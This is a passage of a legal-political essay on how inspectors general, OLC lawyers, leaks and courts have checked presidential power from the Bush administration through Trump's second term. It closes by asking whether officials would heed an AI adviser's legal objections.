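The report had more effect inside the government than outside it. Sinnar (2012), in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, found that the report had reportedly contributed to OLC's decision to temporarily withdraw its support for coercive interrogation. Its contribution is hard to isolate because the Abu Ghraib photographs and the leak of the broad torture opinion came within weeks of the report.

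The public had to wait for a lawsuit to see the inspector general's report. In October 2003, seven months before he finished it, the American Civil Liberties Union requested records of the CIA's abuse of detainees, according to the ACLU's *CIA Inspector General Reports on Detainee Abuse FOIA*. The CIA gave the ACLU a heavily redacted version of the report in 2008 and a fuller one in August 2009. A September 2016 release added details about psychologists who had worked as interrogators, according to Document Afterlives' *CIA OIG Special Review*. Attorney General Eric Holder said reading the report had helped persuade him to order the 2009 criminal inquiry.

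### The leak about secret prisons

The public learned of the CIA's secret prisons mainly because officials talked to a reporter. *Debate Is Growing Within Agency About Legality and Morality of Overseas System* (Priest, 2005), a Washington Post article published on 2 November 2005, described prisons that the CIA had run at various times in eight countries. Priest's sources included current and former intelligence officials and diplomats from three continents. They estimated that the agency had sent more than 100 suspects into the system, including about 30 it considered major terrorism suspects.

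Formal oversight had been very limited. The White House let the CIA brief only the chairmen and vice chairmen of the two intelligence committees, and only in general terms. The Post withheld the names of the Eastern European countries involved after senior officials warned that publishing them could disrupt counterterrorism work and invite retaliation. Officials could therefore still influence what the public learned even after the leak.

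Publicity and the courts had apparently already forced the CIA to move some prisoners. Priest reported that Thailand insisted on closing a site there after press reports revealed it in June 2003. But the CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), in a version released later, says that the site where the agency first held Abu Zubaydah closed in December 2002 for "operational security reasons". Those reasons may have included a fear of publicity, but the June 2003 reports came too late to have caused the closure.

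The CIA's 2004 withdrawal from its site at Guantánamo Bay is clearer evidence of legal pressure. Priest's sources said the agency left because it feared judges would start supervising its prisoners, as they were beginning to supervise the military's. The law influenced where the agency held people, but the agency responded by avoiding the courts.

Priest's article probably added to existing pressure for change. By then, 90 senators had supported a ban on cruel and degrading treatment, and Vice President Dick Cheney and the CIA's director had asked Congress to exempt the agency. Katyal describes the resulting Detainee Treatment Act as a response to Abu Ghraib and other problems. In June 2006, the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that part of the Geneva Conventions protected al Qaeda prisoners. That September, President Bush acknowledged the secret prisons and moved 14 prisoners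 from CIA custody to Guantánamo.

The CIA could still hold prisoners in secret until January 2009, more than three years after Priest's article. That month President Obama, who had just taken office and disagreed with the policy, ordered the agency to close its detention facilities.

Exposure can also encourage officials to destroy evidence. A week after Priest's article, the CIA destroyed its interrogation videotapes. John Durham later investigated the destruction but brought no charges. The inspector general's staff had watched the tapes in 2003, and their written findings survived.

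### The disclosure of warrantless surveillance

The New York Times revealed STELLAR WIND's warrantless interceptions on 16 December 2005, more than four years after they began. The newspaper had held the leaked story for about a year after the administration argued that publishing it would harm national security.

The disclosure led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and, in January 2007, an announcement that a secret court would supervise the surveillance. But Congress then made much of the surveillance easier by passing laws in August 2007 and July 2008 that let the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when they were communicating with Americans. The 2008 law also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation.

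Justice Department lawyers had already narrowed part of the programme in March 2004 without any leak, but the press disclosure let people outside the executive branch argue about the interceptions those lawyers had approved.

It also led to a further investigation, much as Goldsmith's theory would predict. Congress used the 2008 law to require inspectors general to review the surveillance, and they issued a joint report in 2009. The Times then sued for more of the report. Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015) describes what emerged. The inspectors general had found that secrecy made the programme less effective, and that many intelligence officials struggled to identify specific attacks it had prevented. This information would have been useful in 2005, when the president was defending the programme as essential, but most people learned it a decade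 later.

### The FBI's letters

The Justice Department inspector general's review of national security letters was more orderly. These letters let the FBI demand certain records from telephone companies, banks and internet providers without a judge's approval. In the law that renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006, Congress ordered the inspector general, Glenn Fine, to examine how the FBI used them.

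Fine reported in March 2007 that the FBI had made about 8,500 requests through these letters in 2000 and more than 143,000 from 2003 through 2005. His staff examined 77 investigative files and found possible violations that the FBI had missed in 17 of them, or 22%. The sample shows that the FBI's own checks were missing problems, though it cannot establish the exact rate for the whole bureau.

These findings would have been hard to obtain otherwise. Sinnar notes in *Protecting rights from within* that a statute forbade recipients of the letters from revealing them, and that advocacy groups had sued unsuccessfully for information about how often the FBI used them. The FBI had also "significantly understated" its use of them to Congress.

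Fine's staff found a worse practice in the FBI's use of "exigent letters". In these letters, agents asked telephone companies to hand over customer records immediately, claiming an emergency and saying that the bureau had already requested grand jury subpoenas. Often there was no emergency, and the claim about subpoenas was false. Fine counted 739 such letters. The FBI used them much less once it knew he was investigating, and it banned them after his report.

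The bureau gave up a convenient practice that no customer was likely to discover or challenge, which is strong evidence that an inspector general can enforce a legal limit. But the wider dispute over phone records continued. When the government asked what companies could disclose without legal process, OLC answered in November 2008 that the law barred some of these disclosures, according to emptywheel's *Hot Numbers and the 2009 Troubles*. The FBI later asserted a new legal basis for asking companies to hand over records voluntarily. Sinnar wrote in 2012 that Congress had not yet acted on Fine's request to control that power.

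### Which reviews changed practice?

Sinnar studied five investigations by inspectors general at four agencies. Besides the reviews of CIA interrogations and national security letters, they covered the detention of immigrants after September 11, the transfer of the Canadian citizen Maher Arar to Syria, and the military's monitoring of domestic protests. She found large differences in how independent and thorough the investigators were.

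The Justice Department's reviews had the clearest practical results. In 2003, the department's inspector general criticised the government for arbitrarily treating hundreds of immigrants as suspects and holding them for long periods in harsh conditions. Although OLC had deemed the detentions lawful and a court case was still pending, he also criticised government lawyers for failing to question the policy vigorously. Agencies adopted many of his procedural recommendations, and the report helped some former detainees obtain a settlement.

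An inspector general can challenge a policy even when OLC has approved it. He can ask whether officials treated people fairly, as well as whether they broke the law. Asking about fairness helps when judges have not settled what the law requires, but it makes his report weaker evidence that law itself constrained officials.

The reviews did much less to limit agencies' powers. None led to a new policy that prohibited extreme interrogation methods or restricted the power to detain immigrants. Even the strongest reviews rarely led to consequences for senior officials. The exigent letters may have been easier to ban because they were an FBI shortcut, not a programme the president had personally authorised.

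Part of the explanation is that inspectors general can only recommend changes. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, a Texas Law Review article, explains that they influence agencies by publishing reports, drawing criticism from Congress and the press, or referring cases to law enforcement. These methods work less well when the victims are unpopular. Sinnar points out that politicians may have little incentive to protect immigrants, foreigners or Muslims from a policy they think improves security.

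Agencies can also obstruct an investigation or pressure the investigators. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general faced delays in getting information about Arar's transfer. In 2007 the CIA investigated its own inspector general's office, which then accepted an ombudsman to hear complaints against it and a new officer to check the quality of its work. Presidents can go further and remove inspectors general, as Trump did with many in 2025.

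Sinnar also found that the five reviews avoided deciding whether agencies had violated constitutional rights. The investigators may have thought such questions were outside their expertise or belonged to OLC. If so, an inspector general is more useful when OLC has approved a plan based on false factual assumptions, as with waterboarding, than when it has adopted an extreme theory of the president's constitutional powers.

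Sinnar would strengthen inspectors general only modestly. She suggests that Congress require them to review controversial policies more often and publish more, and that it let them compel testimony from former officials. She would not let them enforce their own recommendations, since she thinks they can criticise agencies freely partly because they lack that power. Her reasoning seems plausible, because an agency has more reason to fight an investigator who can directly stop its work.

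### Late and irregular checks

Katyal accepts that leaks, lawsuits and investigations can constrain presidents, but he objects that nobody can predict when or how strongly they will do so. He compares Goldsmith's system to diffusion in chemistry, where scientists can predict how a large group of particles will spread out but not the path of each one. A president may eventually face some constraint, but people still suffer from what he does before then.

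Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme has a one in four chance of becoming public each year. About 32% of such programmes would still be secret after four years, and 10% after eight, though almost all would become public eventually. A president could start one and leave office before anyone outside the government had a chance to object.

The real episodes took years:

| Practice | When it began | What exposed it | First major change | Time before that change |
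|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh CIA interrogation | August 2002 | Internal reports, then leaks and lawsuits | Suspension in June 2004, later reversed | 22 months |
| CIA secret prisons | 2002 | Mainly leaks | Transfer of 14 prisoners in September 2006 | More than four years |
| Warrantless interception | October 2001 | A leak | Court supervision in January 2007 | Over five years |
| Exigent letters | 2003 | A review ordered by Congress | FBI ban in March 2007 | About four years |

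Most of the delay in changing the prisons and the interceptions came before the press exposed them. The first major changes came 10 months after publication for the prisons and 13 months after for the interceptions. This suggests that secrecy was a larger obstacle than slow institutional responses, although much of the surveillance continued on a new legal basis.

Katyal argues that these delays give presidents a large advantage. By the time Congress learns about a policy, agencies may have built their work around it, and it may be hard to reverse. A president who acts secretly also gives Congress no chance to decide whether to allow the policy. Katyal contrasts the Bush administration with Abraham Lincoln, who suspended habeas corpus in 1861 without Congress's permission but called Congress into session and promised to accept its decision.

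The strength of the response can also depend on things that have little to do with the law. The public may forgive a popular president for something it would condemn in an unpopular one, and foreigners affected by American policies cannot vote. Leaks depend on officials willing to break their promises of secrecy, and the leaked information may be incomplete.

Katyal also worries that delayed checks can constrain presidents too much. He thinks the Bush administration's broad claims about Guantánamo provoked the Supreme Court into overreacting, with rulings that could limit later presidents for decades. People who think those rulings protected basic rights will disagree, but his point that delayed checks can be either too weak or too strong does not depend on that example.

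Goldsmith can reply that earlier checks often fail because nobody yet has the information needed to use them. The CIA briefed congressional leaders on interrogation while the programme was running, and its general counsel heard no objections. Goldsmith's evidence also counts against the claim that politics alone limits presidents, because investigators and judges uncovered or restricted practices the administration wanted to keep. He and Katyal mainly disagree about whether these checks are good enough.

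### Can review prolong a policy?

Review can make a disputed policy last longer by making it look legitimate. Katyal thinks this helps explain why Obama kept many of Bush's counterterrorism policies. By 2009, Congress and the courts had examined and changed them, so Obama could more easily defend keeping them. Goldsmith likewise saw that the other branches had confirmed much of the president's power while limiting how he could use it.

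The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, for example, began under Bush's own authority in 2001, and in May 2006 the secret surveillance court approved it under the Patriot Act. The programme continued under court orders until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked one of them. The court's approval made it easier for officials to say the programme was lawful, even though the public could not examine the court's reasoning.

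Even without the court, Bush might have continued the programme on his own authority, with fewer limits. To show that review prolonged a policy, critics need evidence that officials would have stopped without approval, and that evidence is weak here. Their case is stronger for interrogation, because the CIA did stop when its legal protection became doubtful.

Internal reviewers can also lack influence until a leak gives people a reason to listen to them. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, found that an existing civil liberties board inside the executive branch used the controversy over Snowden's disclosures to overcome neglect by presidents.

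To make review depend less on chance, Katyal proposes that major executive and military orders lapse after three or five years unless a president justifies renewing them, ideally with a report to Congress. He models this on the Patriot Act, in which Congress set many surveillance powers to expire after four years. The law that renewed the Act also ordered the review that exposed the exigent letters, so the deadline helped produce an investigation without a leak.

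He admits that an expiry date could make a president bolder by letting him present an extreme policy as temporary. Officials can also renew a policy routinely, as they did with STELLAR WIND before March 2004. But that month's deadline forced Bush to respond to his lawyers' objection, 21 months before the public knew the programme existed.

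## What remains of the check when a president can replace the reviewers?

In March 2004 President Bush gave way to lawyers in his administration, partly because so many of them were ready to resign. At the start of his second term, President Trump dismissed reviewers, filled the senior legal jobs with lawyers who had represented him personally, and told every executive branch employee to treat his or the attorney general's reading of the law as binding. His second term therefore tests what internal legal review can do when a president sets out to control it.

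### Removing the reviewers

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice and reasons. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the White House counsel's office had decided that the dismissals were within his authority, according to *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, which Jack Goldsmith wrote for Executive Functions a month into the term.

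Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that Trump had broken the statute, which Congress intended to make a president explain himself before an inspector general left. She did not reinstate them, partly because he could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again a month later. The inspectors general therefore stayed out of office even though Trump had not given the required explanation.

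According to Goldsmith, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top judge advocates of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. Hegseth said afterwards that he wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks". A statute forbids officials to interfere with these officers' legal advice, but it does not protect their jobs. Their successors may still give independent advice, but they know that their predecessors were dismissed.

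Less prominent lawyers lost their positions too. On inauguration day the Justice Department dismissed the four top officials who ran the immigration courts, and the next day it reportedly reassigned about 20 career officials. It later dismissed more than a dozen prosecutors who had worked on the January 6 cases. Goldsmith thinks these dismissals were partly meant to intimidate. The executive branch has more than 20,000 lawyers, far too many for a president to choose himself, but a few well-known dismissals could make the others more careful about objecting.

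Trump chose his own former lawyers for the top legal posts. Attorney General Pam Bondi had helped defend him in his first impeachment. Todd Blanche, his nominee for deputy attorney general, and Emil Bove, who filled that job in the meantime, had defended him in criminal cases. John Sauer, his nominee for solicitor general, had represented him in the 2024 immunity case, and David Warrington, the White House counsel, had worked for his campaign. Goldsmith thinks no president has relied on former personal lawyers nearly as much as Trump, though Kennedy made his brother attorney general. A president might listen more readily to an objection from a lawyer he trusts, but these lawyers joined an administration that also tested its senior appointees for loyalty.

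The Supreme Court made some removals easier in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which held that a president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). Lower-ranking staff have kept some protection. In July 2026 an appeals court sided with 19 intelligence officers whom the government wanted to dismiss because they had worked on diversity programmes. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the court reasoned that agencies must follow their own dismissal rules even when the order comes from the top. But those rules gave the officers only a chance to appeal or seek reassignment, not a right to keep their jobs.

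A larger case is pending. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) reports that a full federal appeals court will hear a challenge to dismissals that the administration bases on Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president. If the government wins broadly, career lawyers could become almost as easy to dismiss as political appointees.

### Going around OLC

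In the first weeks of 2025 the White House seems to have issued several important executive orders without OLC's usual review. Goldsmith and Robert Bauer gave four reasons for thinking so in Executive Functions' *The Trump Executive Orders as “Radical Constitutionalism”*:

- Many of the orders had legal problems that OLC would normally have raised, and some contradicted its own opinions.
- Russell Vought, Trump's choice to run the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had said in 2024 that his think tank was building a "shadow" OLC.
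- During the transition, lawyers from outside the Justice Department had vetted the draft orders, The New York Times reported.
- When a reporter asked who had advised Trump that agencies need not spend money Congress had appropriated, Leavitt named the White House counsel's office. She said it believed this was "within the president's power to do it, and therefore, he's doing it."

This evidence is circumstantial. An order could have obvious legal flaws because OLC never saw it or because OLC saw it and approved it anyway, and Bauer and Goldsmith admitted that they did not know what process the White House was following. Goldsmith later added that several people had told him OLC was being left out more generally. He once led the office, so he is well placed to hear such reports but may also be more bothered by them than most people.

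Ackerman had feared that the White House counsel's office had grown large enough to do OLC's job. Goldsmith doubts that Warrington's small staff could seriously analyse dozens of disputed initiatives, and worries that the White House may have taken over OLC's authority without doing its work.

The sidelining of OLC ended, or was at least only partial. T. Elliot Gaiser took over the office in August 2025, and it later approved the boat strikes and the seizure of Maduro. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own*, OLC also wrote a memo, still secret, approving the war with Iran. A president who has chosen the head of OLC has less reason to avoid the office, and its approval still reassures his subordinates.

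OLC also concluded in 2026 that executive privilege may cover a president's communications with private advisers, according to *Office of Legal Counsel (OLC)*, Just Security's list of articles about the office. If that view holds and extends to private lawyers, Congress could struggle to find out whether a president had sought legal advice outside the government.

### Whose reading of the law controls?

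On 18 February 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies". It makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties." Employees may not present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States without permission, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court.

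Much of this was already the custom, but the order changes more for independent agencies. OLC used to get their written agreement before advising them. The order is written to bind them whether they agree or not, and after *Slaughter* the president can also dismiss their heads.

The order does not forbid lawyers from telling their superiors that a plan is illegal. Suppose a department's lawyer thinks a statute requires the department to pay out a grant, but the president has declared that he may withhold the money. She can still write a memo saying he is wrong, but she cannot put her view in a regulation or a court filing, where people outside the government might see and use it. The order also does not protect her from being fired for writing the memo.

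Bondi gave Justice Department lawyers a similar message on her first day, when she told them to "zealously advance, protect, and defend" their client's interests. Goldsmith finds this reasonable for lawyers who argue cases in court, but dangerous for those who advise on whether a plan is lawful before it starts. In court, an opponent challenges the government's argument and a judge decides, but when an adviser argues only for the plan, there may be nobody to argue against it.

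### Precedents that did not hold

On his first day back in office Trump ordered agencies not to recognise the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were there unlawfully or temporarily. In 1995 OLC, then under Walter Dellinger, had told Congress that even a statute could not deny such children citizenship, because the Fourteenth Amendment makes them citizens. Trump's order gave its own interpretation of the amendment and declared it the policy of the United States. OLC sometimes reverses itself, but Bauer and Goldsmith point out that it typically explains why in a published opinion.

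The Supreme Court struck the order down on 30 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that children of parents "unlawfully or temporarily present" are citizens at birth (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*). The order never took effect (CBS News, *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order*). The courts stopped the president from carrying out an order that OLC's precedent had not stopped him from signing.

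One could defend Trump's decision to ignore the 1995 opinion as a test case. Bauer and Goldsmith accept that an administration can legitimately challenge an accepted rule to get a new ruling. They doubt that this explains the orders of early 2025, because a test case is usually a single, carefully prepared challenge, while these orders challenged existing law in many areas at once. They suspect, though they call it speculation, that the aim was closer to what Vought had called "radical constitutionalism", in which conservatives would throw off two centuries of wrongly decided precedent.

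OLC set aside the precedent itself when it reviewed the Presidential Records Act. The Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after Watergate, makes a president's official papers public property and requires him to preserve them. The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional* reported that Gaiser concluded in an opinion dated 1 April 2026 that the whole Act is unconstitutional and that Trump "need not further comply with its dictates".

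OLC had taken the opposite view for decades. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* recounts that an OLC deputy told Congress in 1978 that the bill's purposes "may constitutionally be achieved", and that OLC published opinions about the Act in 2004, 2007 and 2021 without questioning its validity. Gaiser answered that the 1978 view had not "withstood the test of time." He called the Supreme Court's 1977 decision against Nixon "wrong" and relied heavily on a 2020 decision that concerns congressional subpoenas for a president's personal papers and does not mention the Act.

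Gaiser also argued that Congress had no power to pass such a law, a claim that even Nixon had not made about the earlier statute. The Just Security article objects that Gaiser never discusses Congress's power over federal property, although OLC had reasoned in 1978 that papers government employees write in the course of their work belong to the government. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who used to work at OLC, said he had "never heard a suggestion that it was unconstitutional", according to CNN's *Trump’s DOJ tells Trump he can hold onto government docs*.

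The administration has defenders on this point. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who served under George W. Bush, calls the post-Watergate Act an overbroad intrusion on the executive branch, although he thinks Congress could probably pass a more thoughtful law. According to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), presidents had decided for themselves what to do with their papers for some 200 years. The White House also promised to keep training staff to preserve records, and said that they could not delete e-mails from its system. Record-keeping may therefore change less in practice than the opinion allows.

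Historians and a watchdog group sued within days. On 20 May 2026 Judge John Bates, a Bush appointee, found the Presidential Records Act probably constitutional, according to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. He ordered White House staff to comply with the Act and "not rely on the OLC opinion". CBS News noted that the order does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance. Yet two of the three kinds of records Bates worried about were those the president or vice president creates and those the president discards. Appeals judges questioned the government's lawyer sharply on 16 October, according to *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

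The lawsuit also bears on research into whether lawyers constrain presidents. The White House papers that the Act preserves are among the few places where historians might find a lawyer's objection that never became public. If a president can destroy those papers, historians will have a much harder time learning what his lawyers told him and how he responded.

### The argument for presidential control

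Trump's aides have said openly what they wanted to change. Vought complained in 2023 that first-term lawyers would "come in and say it's not legal, you can't do that". He did not want Trump to waste time "having fights in the Oval Office about whether something is legal." Mark Paoletta, OMB's general counsel, said that too many of those lawyers "disagreed with the president and tried to thwart him". He wanted their successors to be as aggressive as possible in helping the president carry out his agenda.

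A constitutional argument supports letting presidents replace the reviewers. The Constitution gives the executive power to one elected person and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed, which requires him to decide what the laws mean. Government lawyers help him decide, but they hold only the authority he has delegated to them, and no voter chose them. If a lawyer blocks a policy by treating a debatable reading of a statute as settled, the lawyer has overridden the person voters elected to make that decision.

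Courts can also correct a lawyer who is too permissive, if someone can sue, but they rarely correct one who is too cautious, because a plan the president drops does not reach a judge. Legomsky thought OLC was wrong in 2014 to refuse deferred action for the parents of DACA recipients, and no court reviewed that refusal. A president who wants judges to decide such questions must be willing to act against his lawyers' advice.

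Goldsmith accepts much of this. He calls the president "the Supreme Court for the executive branch" and agrees that some government lawyers are too restrictive. But he argues that authority to interpret the law does not allow a president to ignore it. The Constitution also gives judges the power to decide cases, and nobody would think they had used it properly if they disregarded the law. He concludes that a president who makes his wishes lawful by declaring them so runs "a lawless presidency except to the extent checked by the federal courts" or, less likely, by Congress.

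Goldsmith's clearest example is TikTok. The Supreme Court had unanimously upheld a law banning the app, and Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days and to assure companies that they had broken no law. Goldsmith says that Trump's only reason was that he disliked the policy, and that the Court ruled in 1838 that presidents have no general power to set laws aside. He slightly overstates the point about Trump's reason, since the order did say that Trump needed time to review national security concerns and negotiate a deal, but wanting more time does not give a president the power to excuse people from a statute.

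Vought's own example also supports Goldsmith's argument. Vought wanted a future president to be able to put down riots without lawyers telling him that he was misusing his powers. He was objecting to the warning itself, which goes further than asking lawyers to read the law differently. Most of the lawyers he and Paoletta complained about, including some who threatened to resign in January 2021, were Trump's own appointees, which weakens the claim that unaccountable officials had frustrated an elected president.

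The later OLC opinions do not entirely fit Goldsmith's picture of a president who does not consult the law. Gaiser's opinion on presidential records runs to more than 40 pages and argues from cases and history, so somebody in the administration evidently thought a legal argument was worth having. It is harder to tell whether anyone wanted to find out if Trump had to obey the Presidential Records Act, or whether OLC was approving a decision already made. The opinion's thin treatment of the strongest opposing argument suggests that the decision came first, but does not prove it.

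### Refusals and resignations

Some lawyers still refused to carry out orders. In February 2025 Bove told federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney, resigned rather than comply, and several other prosecutors followed. Bove put her top prosecutors on leave and eventually found a lawyer in Washington who would sign the request to dismiss the case. The judge then dismissed the charges permanently, so that the administration could not hold them over the mayor.

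This dispute was about a prosecution rather than advice on a presidential plan, but it shows why threatening to resign en masse, as officials did in 2004 and 2021, may now be less effective. Bush and Trump gave way when mass resignations would have hurt them, but Bove was willing to lose the people who objected. A threat to resign does not constrain officials who would welcome the vacancies, as long as they can still find one person to sign.

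An honest lawyer can still have some effect in court. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a career Justice Department lawyer, admitted to a judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake, which achieved more than an internal memo could have. The department dismissed Reuveni, but the courts pressed the government to help bring Abrego Garcia back, and in December a judge ordered his release from detention.

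Plans that Trump dropped because his lawyers advised against them are much harder to find, but such plans would leave little public trace in any administration. In one reported disagreement, a political appointee restrained the head of OLC. Wonkette's *Trump Federal Judge Pick Loves Long Walks On The Beach*, a satirical blog post, quotes a Bloomberg Law report in which anonymous sources said that Gaiser, soon after arriving, proposed an opinion that would have used an 1873 statute to forbid the transport of anything connected to an abortion. Blanche did not take it up, apparently because he wanted to avoid a political fight over a nationwide ban. If the account is right, it supports Posner and Vermeule, since political concerns blocked a ban that the president's chief legal adviser was ready to approve.

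The Senate had a chance to question Gaiser about his work when Trump nominated him for a federal judgeship in November 2026. In *On the Gaiser Nomination* (2026), the military law experts Fidell and Lepper opposed him because of his advice on the Iran war and the boat strikes. Talking Points Memo pointed out that in 2014 senators had used David Barron's nomination to obtain a secret OLC memo on drone strikes. But Gaiser's nomination failed before any hearing, for reasons other than his legal advice. Senator John Cornyn told CBS News that he blocked it because Gaiser was not a Texan, had no trial experience and had not been properly vetted (*Cornyn blocks Trump's nomination of top DOJ official to federal district court*). Townhall's *Trump Just Withdrew a Judicial Nominee, Thanks to John Cornyn* (2026) reported that Trump withdrew the nomination on 30 November and that Gaiser still leads OLC.

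### How much can the courts replace?

Judges have done much of what internal legal review used to do. *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, published in the newsletter Executive Functions in December 2025, found that Trump had gained unprecedented control within the executive branch but had a mixed record outside it. It predicted that his constitutional programme would look less menacing if he lost most of four pending disputes, over tariffs, birthright citizenship, deportations under the Alien Enemies Act and the president's power to dismiss Federal Reserve officials. He has since lost the tariff case, by six votes to three in February 2026, and the birthright citizenship case.

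But a court usually acts after the order has been signed, and sometimes after it has had its intended effect. Judges ruled that Trump's orders against particular law firms were unlawful, but by then the orders had already made some firms give in and others cautious. Early in the term, the Justice Department also resisted court orders by reading them as narrowly as it could, or by claiming to continue the same cuts under a different legal authority. Earlier administrations had used these tactics too, though Goldsmith says never on such a scale. An objection from an OLC lawyer before the signing would have spared people these delays, if the president had listened.

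Courts also provide the weakest check on decisions about war, where OLC's answer matters most. Parents could sue over birthright citizenship, and historians could sue over presidential records. Nobody had sued to stop the boat strikes by December 2025, and Executive Functions said any such suit would be futile. In January 2026, relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in a strike the previous October sued the United States for wrongful death, but such a suit can only follow a death. Replacing the internal reviewers can therefore remove the only lawyers who might have objected before anyone was killed.

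### Were the sceptics right?

Events under Trump support Ackerman's prediction that political appointees and a powerful White House counsel would give an aggressive president what he wanted. They also fit Renan's historical argument that presidents keep arrangements for internal review only while they find them useful. Trump changed these arrangements without a new statute, using his powers to appoint, dismiss and issue directives. Where a statute did restrict him, as with the inspectors general, he broke it and kept most of what he had gained.

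The stronger claim, that the lawyers had never constrained anyone, fits the evidence less well. If first-term lawyers had only ratified Trump's wishes, his aides would have had little reason to replace them with more compliant ones. Vought and Paoletta also complain that lawyers got in the way. Their complaints are useful evidence because they wanted the blocked policies, whereas former government lawyers have an interest in saying that presidents listened to them.

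Their testimony also has problems. Aides may blame lawyers for policies that failed because they were impractical or badly prepared, and they can use claims of obstruction to justify dismissals. Trump may also have removed some people to punish them or to reward allies, whatever they had done as reviewers. Even so, documents from the time confirm that his own appointees refused him in at least one important case, the letter to Georgia in 2021, and that he gave way.

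Trump's second term therefore suggests that internal legal review did constrain presidents, but only while they left people in place who were willing to refuse. Most presidents since Ford did so, perhaps because they respected the law, or because approval was worth more to them from an office that could refuse. A later president could again appoint independent lawyers and revoke the February 2025 order, but future lawyers in these jobs will know how quickly a president can replace them. Executive Functions also expects Trump's methods of control to outlast him and Democratic presidents to adapt them for their own purposes.

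## Would officials heed an AI adviser that objects on legal grounds?

An AI adviser tells officials whether a plan is lawful but does not carry it out. If a president has replaced his lawyers, his staff might still have an AI adviser, and it might call a plan illegal when none of the lawyers would. But presidents have often listened to lawyers for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the legal analysis, and an AI adviser may give a president no comparable reason to listen.

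The nearest real example comes from the military. The War Department (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, announced GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform, on 9 December 2025. Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*, reported that within minutes someone asked it about a hypothetical commander who fires a second missile at two survivors of a strike on a suspected drug boat. The chatbot replied that this was "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey."

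The exchange first appeared in an anonymous Reddit post, although a military source told Straight Arrow News, a news site, that the chatbot had given a similar answer to the same kind of question. The answer is consistent with the Pentagon's law of war manual. It came three months after the real strike on survivors, too late to prevent it. The military went on attacking boats, but there is no sign that anyone with the power to stop the strikes asked for AI advice, so the continued attacks don't show that commanders ignore it.

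### What a lawyer can withhold

In 2004 James Comey refused the White House's request to sign off on a surveillance programme, which forced other officials to go ahead openly without him. Nobody needs an AI system's signature to renew a programme or issue an order. A president could require one, but he could also revoke that requirement as soon as the system objected.

Officials also want the protection from prosecution that an OLC opinion gives them. A chatbot has no authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, so its approval probably protects nobody, and an officer who already has OLC's approval keeps that protection even if the chatbot objects. Officials might even avoid asking it, because a prosecutor could later cite its objection as evidence that they knew the risk.

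An AI system cannot resign. Its developer could withdraw it from government use, but that would be a company's decision about a contract, and officials could probably buy a competitor's product. Copies of the system also cannot threaten to resign together, as the Justice Department's division heads did in January 2021. If a thousand copies of one model raised the same objection, it would still amount to one opinion, and all of them would keep working.

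Reputation is a less one-sided factor, because an AI adviser could earn a good one if people checked its answers against later court rulings and found them usually right. For now, an official who disregards its advice can correctly say that chatbots make mistakes. It would have been harder to dismiss Harold Koh that way, and his reputation made his approval of the Libya bombing valuable.

Officials may heed a lawyer's objection because the lawyer could later testify, write a memoir or talk to a reporter. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems in the executive branch will not expose wrongdoing by default, because their builders will have to design them to keep government secrets. They expect officials to notice this and perhaps give such systems their most controversial work. They leave open whether designers could make a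 system report to Congress in appropriate cases.

### The same memorandum from two authors

Suppose a secret surveillance programme will expire on Friday unless the president renews it. On Tuesday he receives a two-page memo explaining that the programme violates a statute. In one version, the acting attorney general wrote the memo. In the other, an AI system wrote the same words from the same files, and the acting attorney general has no objection of his own.

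| What happens if the president renews anyway | Acting attorney general wrote the memorandum | AI system produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's signature | He has to find another official or sign alone | The acting attorney general signs as usual |
| Protection for the people running the programme | They may lose the Justice Department's approval | They keep it |
| Staff | The acting attorney general may resign, and others with him | Nobody leaves |
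| If the press finds out | He must explain why he overruled his chief legal officer | He must explain why he trusted his lawyers over a chatbot |
| If Congress investigates | It can question the author under oath | It can ask for the log, if anyone kept it |

The two memoranda contain the same argument, so a president who wants to obey the law and trusts the analysis might respond to both in the same way. Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about consequences, would see a large difference. He could face several problems by Friday if he ignores the acting attorney general's memorandum, but if he ignores the AI system's, he faces only what a court or Congress might do later, if either finds out.

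Bush's conduct in March 2004 suggests that an AI adviser's legal objection would have failed, since he changed course only when his senior officials were about to resign. Their willingness to give up their jobs may also have shown him how serious they thought the problem was. An AI system can't show that in the same way, because it gives up nothing by objecting.

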